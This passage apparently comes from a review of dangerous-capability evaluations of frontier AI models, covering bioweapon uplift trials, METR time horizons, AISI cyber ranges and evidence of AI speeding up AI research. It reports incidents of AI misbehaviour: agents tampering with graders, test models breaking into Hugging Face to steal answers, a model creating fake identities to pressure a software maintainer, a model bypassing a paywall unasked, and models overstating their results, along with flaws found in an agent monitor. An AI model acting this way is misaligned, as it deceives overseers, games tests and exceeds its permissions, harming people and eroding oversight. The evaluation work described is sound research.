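Specialists grade the plans without knowing which writers had access to a model. The model provides "material uplift" if, on at least one measure of plan quality, it improves both new plans and revised ones. Each improvement must be statistically significant and equal at least 10 per cent of the measure's scale. The 10 per cent minimum keeps trivial differences from counting as uplift in a very large trial, where even small differences can be statistically significant.

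The threshold counts as passed only if three further conditions hold. Specialists must rate at least 10 per cent of the model-assisted plans as showing expert-level instruction. More than 70 per cent of those plans must have involved practical technical guidance from the model. And the specialists' estimates of the chance of success must exceed a figure based on how often real attempts have succeeded.

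Gupta and colleagues tested the criteria on an unreleased model with 527 participants. The share of assisted plans that reached expert level ranged from 19 per cent for biological weapons to 69 per cent for chemical weapons, but only radiological weapons met the test for material uplift. The chemical plans did not improve enough to meet it, which shows that a model can give expert-level help without providing material uplift.

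These criteria are a real improvement because readers know in advance what result would change the conclusion. But Gupta and colleagues use a Bonferroni correction, which raises the standard of evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this correction can hide real risks. Requiring two significant results makes the study even more likely to miss a real effect. If each comparison had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64 per cent of the time.

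The comparison of revised plans has a different weakness. Nobody revised a plan for a second day without the model, so some of the improvement may come from having more time, which would exaggerate the model's effect. A fourth group that revised its plans using only the internet would solve this problem.

After the radiological result, Amazon added training examples aimed at that kind of help and updated its content filters. In a repeat of the test, the result no longer exceeded the criteria. This is evidence that the new safeguards worked on these participants, but it does not show how much the model could help someone who got past them.

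## Tests of models working on their own with code and tools

Because agent tests need no volunteers, testers can repeat them on each new model within a week or two. The tests therefore provide much of the evidence on how autonomous capability is changing.

### How an agent test works

Testers first build an environment, usually a computer or small network cut off from the outside world. They write the instructions and decide which tools the model may use, such as a terminal or a code editor. A program called a scaffold gives the model the task, then runs each command the model writes and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Another program grades the result, for example by running the model's code on inputs the model has not seen.

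METR runs the best-known tests of this kind and describes the process in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a suitable scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model on each of the main tasks six times, for roughly a thousand runs in all. In theory this takes a day, but it usually takes at least one or two weeks because software breaks and some tasks need repair.

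Reviewers also have to look for reward hacks, in which an agent scores points without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the grading program. The models that broke into Hugging Face were also looking for test answers. METR uses keyword searches and language models to flag suspicious runs, and several people check those runs before the score counts.

### From human working times to a time horizon

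A success rate means little on its own because it depends on which tasks the testers picked. In the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, Kwa and colleagues (2025) instead measured a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by people who succeed, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses expert estimates instead.

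METR then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the length doubles. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50 per cent. Ellison and colleagues fitted the same type of curve to written questions, using a question's difficulty where this curve uses human working time.

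Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon and *b* is 1. Halving the horizon twice gives 30 minutes, so the log-odds of success on a 30-minute task are 2 and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−2), or about 88 per cent. Doubling the horizon twice gives eight hours, so the log-odds for an eight-hour task are −2 and the chance of success is about 12 per cent.

| Time the task takes a person | Agent's chance of success |
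|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 88% |
| 1 hour | 73% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 27% |
| 8 hours | 12% |

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. This agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 46 minutes. If *b* were only 0.5, the two-hour horizon would stay the same, but the 80 per cent horizon would fall to about 18 minutes. Two agents with the same 50 per cent horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability on short tasks.

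An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take people, not how long the agent can keep working, as is often assumed. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

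METR times professionals who are seeing each task for the first time, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. The horizon has grown faster since then.

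### Where the measure runs out

To find the 50 per cent point, METR needs tasks that a model fails about half the time, and it has been running out of them. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and in February METR (2026) described even its enlarged set as nearly saturated. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than 12 times the lower, a gap that represents over a year of progress if horizons double every four months.

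In May 2026 METR added a notice that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The choice of statistical method had also started to affect the results more. When METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent, while those of earlier models changed less (METR, 2026).

Estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) notes that METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates these times. Taking them into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If METR's workers were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individual experts differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the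 analysis, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the growth rate. The growth rate could be affected if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

Each doubling of the time a task takes people may not make it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does. For the models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models had already passed this easier range by early 2025, so it can't explain the fast growth in time horizons since then.

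*How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, notes that only 14 tasks fell in the range of task lengths that mattered most at the time. Most of these were security puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies train their models to do. Solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon, even if the model had not improved at anything else.

In November 2026 METR published a larger set of tasks, including much longer ones and some that are more open-ended (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave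 a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a 20 per cent chance of more than 40 hours. A work week is about 40 hours, so progress has been near the top of that range. However, the lengths of METR's new tasks are estimates, because hiring several experts to spend weeks on each task would be expensive.

### Attacking computer systems

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the same method for computer security, but sets the required success rate at 80 per cent. In its tasks, an agent must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

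In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, and METR's results for software imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. The two organisations use different tasks, so their agreement gives more confidence in the estimate.

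Two models then exceeded the trend. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its longest task was only 12 hours.

For all of these figures, AISI limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The published trend therefore describes agents with limited tokens and a simple scaffold, while a well-funded attacker could give an agent far more tokens and a more elaborate scaffold.

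AISI also tests agents on whole attacks in two cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. Mythos Preview had already become the first model to complete it, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported. AISI said that two years earlier the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks.

In May AISI reported on a newer version of the same model, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt:

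| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved |

No model had completed Cooling Tower before. With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds six times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent, so the gap between the two models on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The results show much more clearly that both models can sometimes finish a long attack without help. The result for the newer version also shows that tests of an early version may not apply to the one a developer releases.

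Both ranges are easier to attack than a real company's network because the agent starts with access and nobody is defending the network.

### Doing AI research

On AI research, another capability that developers track closely, agents' results range from impressive to very poor, depending on what the testers ask for.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, measured how well agents did work that the company's researchers gave them. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged by type of work from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

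Epoch AI, a research group, set a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

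The main reason for the difference is probably that people directed OpenAI's agents. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, whereas Epoch's task left those decisions to the model.

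The choice of tasks also widens the gap between the two results. OpenAI's researchers presumably hand over work they expect an agent to manage, which raises the success rate. Some of the improvement since March may come from researchers learning what to hand over, though they may also be handing over harder work. Epoch's comparison is unusually demanding because a method worth publishing is the best of many ideas people tried. A typical researcher with the same budget might not have matched it either, so achieving 15 per cent of the gain doesn't mean the model is 15 per cent as good as a person.

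Other tests also find that agents are weaker when a task takes judgement. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own everyday work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

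Better models still help when a person supplies the judgement. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task was a favourable case because participants could check their progress by timing the program.

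Even agents with no good ideas of their own could speed up research considerably by doing the engineering. If engineering takes 60 per cent of the time on a project and agents reduce that part to almost nothing, the project would go about 2.5 times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from speeding up the other 40 per cent, which might be choosing questions, waiting for experiments or interpreting the results. Task tests don't measure how time divides between these parts, so they can't give the overall speed-up. METR tried to estimate that from inside a company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

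### What became of the self-replication tests

In 2023, ARC Evals tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could replicate themselves. These were among the first agent tests of leading models. To replicate itself, a model would have to get hold of its own files, pay for computers to run on, install itself there and avoid being shut down. Testers can test a model on most of these steps separately in a sandbox.

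In April 2025 AISI released RepliBench, a set of tests meant to detect self-replication abilities as they emerge. That December AISI reported that models' self-replication capabilities were increasing fast, according to Transformer. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had both reduced the role of self-replication in their frameworks.

The individual steps of autonomous replication are mostly ordinary computing and security work, which other agent tests now cover in more depth. METR, the successor to ARC Evals, has concentrated on the time horizon, a much more general measure of autonomous capability. Completing each step in a sandbox also doesn't show that a model could survive for long while its developer, cloud companies and the police were trying to find it. But general tests can miss a model that is unusually good at this particular combination of skills, so there is still some reason to keep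 running replication tests.

### Agents in biology

Agent tests in biology are newer, and most of them run entirely on a computer. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT, an agent has to rebuild a biological AI tool from the published papers that describe it. In SecureBio's testing, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 77.9 and 106.6 per cent, depending on the task, and in some cases outperformed the published results.

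This matters because scientists who build a risky tool may publish the paper but withhold the software. If an agent can rebuild the tool from the paper, withholding the software gives much less protection. The agent still needs suitable data and computing power, which the scientists or their suppliers may be able to restrict.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, which Turner quotes at length, describes two further agent tests. In one, EUREKA-Bench, the model has to develop a new method for predicting something in biology, such as how stable a protein is or which bacteria a virus can infect. OpenAI scores the accuracy of the predictions and the novelty of the method separately. This is sensible because a model could predict accurately with a standard method, or invent a new one that doesn't work. OpenAI runs the test because it believes open-ended creativity could lead to dangerous research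 that nobody anticipated.

For the other test, the company Sequitur Research simulated a well-equipped automated laboratory. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a way to check the results, a project that would take weeks in a real laboratory. Without further instructions, it planned the experiment, operated the instruments, handled samples and interpreted the data, and it had to recover from its own mistakes.

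The simulation tests whether a model notices that an experiment is going wrong and changes its plan, which a written exam can't test. But a simulated experiment can fail only in ways the programmers thought to include, which may leave out real causes of failure such as a contaminated bottle or a badly fitted tube. A good result would be strongest as evidence about people who already have an automated laboratory. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift, so a high score would not lead to any particular decision.

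OpenAI also asked two experts in pandemic science to test whether the model would come up with new biological threats from only short, open-ended prompts. They found it weak at combining known ideas creatively. Together with the ReproBAIT result, this resembles the pattern in AI research, where agents are much better at carrying out a known idea than at finding a new one. However, the finding is the opinion of only two experts, who were deliberately imitating someone without specialist knowledge. An expert who already had an idea would mostly need the skills that ReproBAIT tests.

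### What tidy tasks leave out

Nearly all of these tests use tasks with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Understanding AI, a newsletter, points out that tasks in real workplaces are often connected to other tasks, often involve other people, and may not have a clear goal. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of grading it automatically.

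Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure this gap by comparing company data on real work with estimates of the horizons that matching models would have on METR's tasks. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as that inside Google. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents are 80 per cent reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

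That is hard to reconcile with agents completing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, unless success falls very slowly as tasks get longer, with *b* at about 0.4 in the earlier formula. One explanation is that many failures have little to do with length. An agent that doesn't know something everyone on the team knows can fail a ten-minute job. Researchers may also hand over a long task only when it suits an agent unusually well.

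The size of the gap also depends on the success rate. At 50 per cent, OpenAI's internal horizon seems to be two to three hours, compared with about a work week on METR's tasks, a gap of roughly 13 to 20 times. These comparisons are rough because Naam had to convert scores from another index to get the benchmark horizons, and some of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers handed over may have been impossible for anyone.

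A gap measured on office or research work probably overstates the gap for computer attacks. An attacker can usually tell right away whether a break-in has worked, as with a test graded by a program. Attackers can also pick targets that suit their tools and abandon the rest, whereas an employee has to do the job at hand.

The attack tests lack a defender, which is their most important omission. Suppose each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had a 5 per cent chance of alerting a defender, who would then stop the attack. An agent that succeeds in 60 per cent of attempts on an undefended network would succeed in about 12 per cent. If the chance were 2 per cent per step, it would succeed in about 31 per cent. Real defenders vary far more than these two rates, and an agent might learn to be more careful, so the existing results can't show which figure is closer.

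Some of this gap will remain no matter how good the tests become. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, military systems or real crises, and that evaluators should not try to make them do so, given the recent containment failures. Evaluators can still add defenders to a simulated network, and AISI is building ranges that include them.

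## What real use and incidents have shown

Real use includes much of what tests leave out, such as unclear goals, colleagues, live networks, and people who have had months to learn what a model is good for. It can also reveal dangers that no tester thought to look for. This is partly why SecureBio puts actual attacks and near misses at the top of its ranking of evidence.

The main weakness of observation is that it has no control group. If a company's research speeds up after its staff get a better model, nobody can see how fast it would have gone without the model. The company may also have hired more people or bought more computers. The lack of a control group matters most when a model helps people who could already do the work, and much less when a model does something nobody asked for.

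### Whether AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic

In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic describes two ways to meet its threshold for automated research. The first is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three parts:

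- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to factors such as more staff or computing power.
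- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a developer normally triples both the computing power it uses for training and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, which has the same effect as using nine times the computing power. Two years at that pace would multiply the total by nine twice, so doubling the rate means about 81-fold progress in a single year, not 18-fold.

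Tests of agents on research tasks can't show whether this is happening, so evaluators have to look at the company itself.

#### Surveys and lines of code

A simple way to find out whether AI speeds up research is to ask the people who use it. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, people reported working about three times as fast with AI, but thought the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even those figures. People can easily overestimate how much time a tool saves, and some of the extra work may not be worth much.

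Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded, partly from a staff survey, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. In an outside review, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's argument but accepted the conclusion, mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The survey was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating it completely.

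The amount of code people write is easier to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in a period before coding agents, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied standard economic models to the figure and estimated that coding agents alone should more than double a researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with this estimate, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

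#### METR's study inside the company

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. They examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

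The public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted one trend to the scores from before October 2025 and another to the scores since then. The newer trend rose 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Small differences in this ratio can mean very different amounts of progress. The table below applies METR's figures to the policy's example of ninefold yearly growth. The calculation assumes that each extra point on the index requires the same proportional increase in effective computing power, which may be only roughly true.

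| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 11-fold |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 | 22-fold |
| Bottom of the main interval | 1.5 | 27-fold |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 65-fold |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2.0 | 81-fold |
| Top of the main interval | 2.8 | 470-fold |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 585-fold |

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and METR thought most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

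When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Data on unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one sudden jump, with the pace otherwise unchanged, could explain the data on public models alone. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) That explanation is much harder to defend once the internal models are included. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which makes sense because a model can start helping with research long before its public release. Some models are never released. According to Axios' *Anthropic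 sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release an internal model that seemed more powerful than its best public one.

#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR had no comparable company working without AI, so it compared Anthropic with its own past. Any other change since October 2025 could therefore distort the result. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but it was less sure about other factors. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason. A slow stretch before late 2025 could also have made ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration.

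METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has risen to 1.9 times its earlier level, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would still be about 1.2 times its earlier level. An 80 per cent share would probably satisfy the policy, which requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. But Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and METR could not publish some of the evidence behind its guess.

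One researcher said in an interview that colleagues used to leave some ideas untested because coding each one could take a day or two. With AI, they now try far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but some researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

If AI is doubling the pace of progress, it must be making researchers much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

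Progress depends on both better algorithms and the amount of computing power used in training. In the policy's example, 81-fold progress with only the usual threefold growth in computing power would require a 27-fold improvement in algorithms, or three years' worth in one year. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

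Second, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple Cobb-Douglas model, a standard economic formula for combining inputs, in which labour and experimental computing power matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the usual growth in computing power, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate for tripling to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

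Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The agreement doesn't prove much. People voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If labour counted for two-thirds instead of half, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress would take about five times as much labour, not nine.

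Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, since better models would speed up the researchers who build the next ones. A simple extrapolation would then put superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But if easy ideas run out, as Cotra notes, AI would have to help more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. The extrapolation also assumes that gains on well-specified tasks carry over to the open-ended parts of research, where most agents have done poorly so far.

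#### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions included intermediate measures of training, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said they were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, especially for a company worried about a race, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement. Even the full evidence might not be conclusive, since METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

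METR took no payment and kept control of its methods and conclusions. It accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and one team member had turned down a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, so the study can't show whether safety work was keeping up.

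Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the results came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to improve AI more slowly.

### How Anthropic came to judge the threshold met

In its public August 2026 risk report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two and concluded that it had not met the threshold. According to SiliconANGLE, it also said it was less confident of this conclusion than before. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two.

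METR read both versions and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that figures in the private report implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. The phrase "less than a factor of 2" was therefore accurate but misleading, because the measurements are nowhere near precise enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

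Anthropic changed its position in the documents for its share sale. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions:

- **26 October:** Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **2 November:** It added that this had already happened to it in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **10 November:** It said it had determined that it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

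One day before the last filing, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also said the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. The system card and the filing are compatible, because the first concerns one model and the second concerns the company's rate of progress. But testing models one at a time is a poor fit for this threshold. A company's rate of progress depends on many models, researchers and computers together, so a test of any single model could miss an acceleration.

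Basing the decision on expectations is sensible. A benchmark score appears only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for a clear trend would act late. But outsiders can't check the forecasts. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and the forecasts METR saw are redacted. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted study, thought the public evidence already showed that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. That is a reasonable reading of the main estimate, but the alternative analyses leave room for doubt.

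### The break-in at Hugging Face

The lack of a control group matters little for the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Nobody had asked the models to leave their security test and look for answers there, so there was no human attacker who might have succeeded with other tools.

The incident is strong evidence of capability because the models got into a real company's systems, not a simulated network without defenders. But one success doesn't show how often they would succeed or how they would do against other companies.

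A test score can be misleading if the model stole the answers. The theft raises the score without making the model better at the task, but it may demonstrate more skill at attacking computers than an honest score would. Evaluators who threw out the run as invalid would lose the most important result.

Rare behaviour of this kind is hard to find before release. Suppose, for illustration, that a model tries to leave its test environment once in every thousand runs, and that someone notices each time. Ten runs would have about a 1 per cent chance of showing it, while 3,000 would have a 95 per cent chance. A company that uses agents all day may therefore discover behaviour that its evaluators had almost no chance of seeing.

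The incident also showed that a dangerous-capability test can itself cause harm. Evaluators often remove a model's safeguards and push for its best performance, so they rely heavily on the test environment to contain it. Monitoring adds a second layer of protection, but it can have gaps too. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities in it as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the live system, though METR has not verified this. METR also investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated during the break-in.

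Anthropic has reported problems similar to OpenAI's. It says that during a test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic also says that Claude, without being told to, got around a paywall to collect public vote totals from the US state of Georgia while working on an internal statistics project. This was far less serious than a break-in, but it happened during ordinary work, so it can't be explained as a reaction to an artificial test.

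In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The increase seems right, because an incident shows that a model was both able and inclined to do something, while a capability test shows only that it was able.

### Five biology cases

In September 2026, Anthropic reported five biology-related cases involving its models. Such cases are much harder to interpret than a break-in. A developer can read a conversation, but it usually can't tell whether the user has a laboratory, carries out the work or means harm. A worrying question may come from a scientist with an ordinary reason to ask. Even if the user does intend harm, the conversation doesn't show whether they could have got the same help from a textbook or another model.

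The number of reported cases is also a poor measure of how common the problem is. Five reports would imply about 25 cases if a company's monitoring caught one in five, but only five or six if it caught nine in ten. An increase in reports could come from better monitoring, and the count leaves out people who use models with no monitoring.

For tests built around novices, the most important detail of an incident is how much training the users had. Conversations from complete beginners would show whether real novices ask the kinds of questions that trial participants ask. If the users were trained biologists, novice trials would be a poor guide to the danger they pose. Most of the controlled evidence so far concerns novices, so even a few well-documented cases with skilled users would be a good reason to start trials with experts.

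Anthropic has already widened its safeguards to cover more than help for novices. Observing real use could help show whether the wider restrictions are worth the burden they place on legitimate scientists, but only if Anthropic also counts the harmless requests it blocks.

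## Whether the tests measure the danger they stand for

Severe incidents are rare and evaluators can't wait for more of them, so most decisions about models still rely on tests. Those tests measure the danger only indirectly, since evaluators can't, for example, check a virology benchmark against the number of epidemics that users cause. Psychologists can't directly observe traits such as intelligence and anxiety either, and AI researchers have started to borrow their methods.

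### Where construct validity comes from

An employer who tests job applicants with wooden blocks only needs to know whether the scores predict how well people later do the job. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, dealt with tests that have no such outcome to check against. They called the hidden attribute that a test is meant to measure a construct. They argued that whenever no outcome fully captures the construct, testers must investigate construct validity, which is whether the test measures it.

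In one of their examples, test scores correlate at 0.5 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That is enough to predict sweating, but claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence. The scores should also track other signs of anxiety, such as friends' ratings of how tense a student is. And they should not track ambition, which could explain the sweating equally well.

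A measure can become more trustworthy than the evidence that first supported it. People first accepted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt. Scientists later came to trust the readings more than touch because they were more consistent and fitted a theory of heat. SecureBio hopes for something similar when it proposes calibrating written tests against laboratory trials. But anyone could check a thermometer many times a day, while there has been only one large laboratory trial so far.

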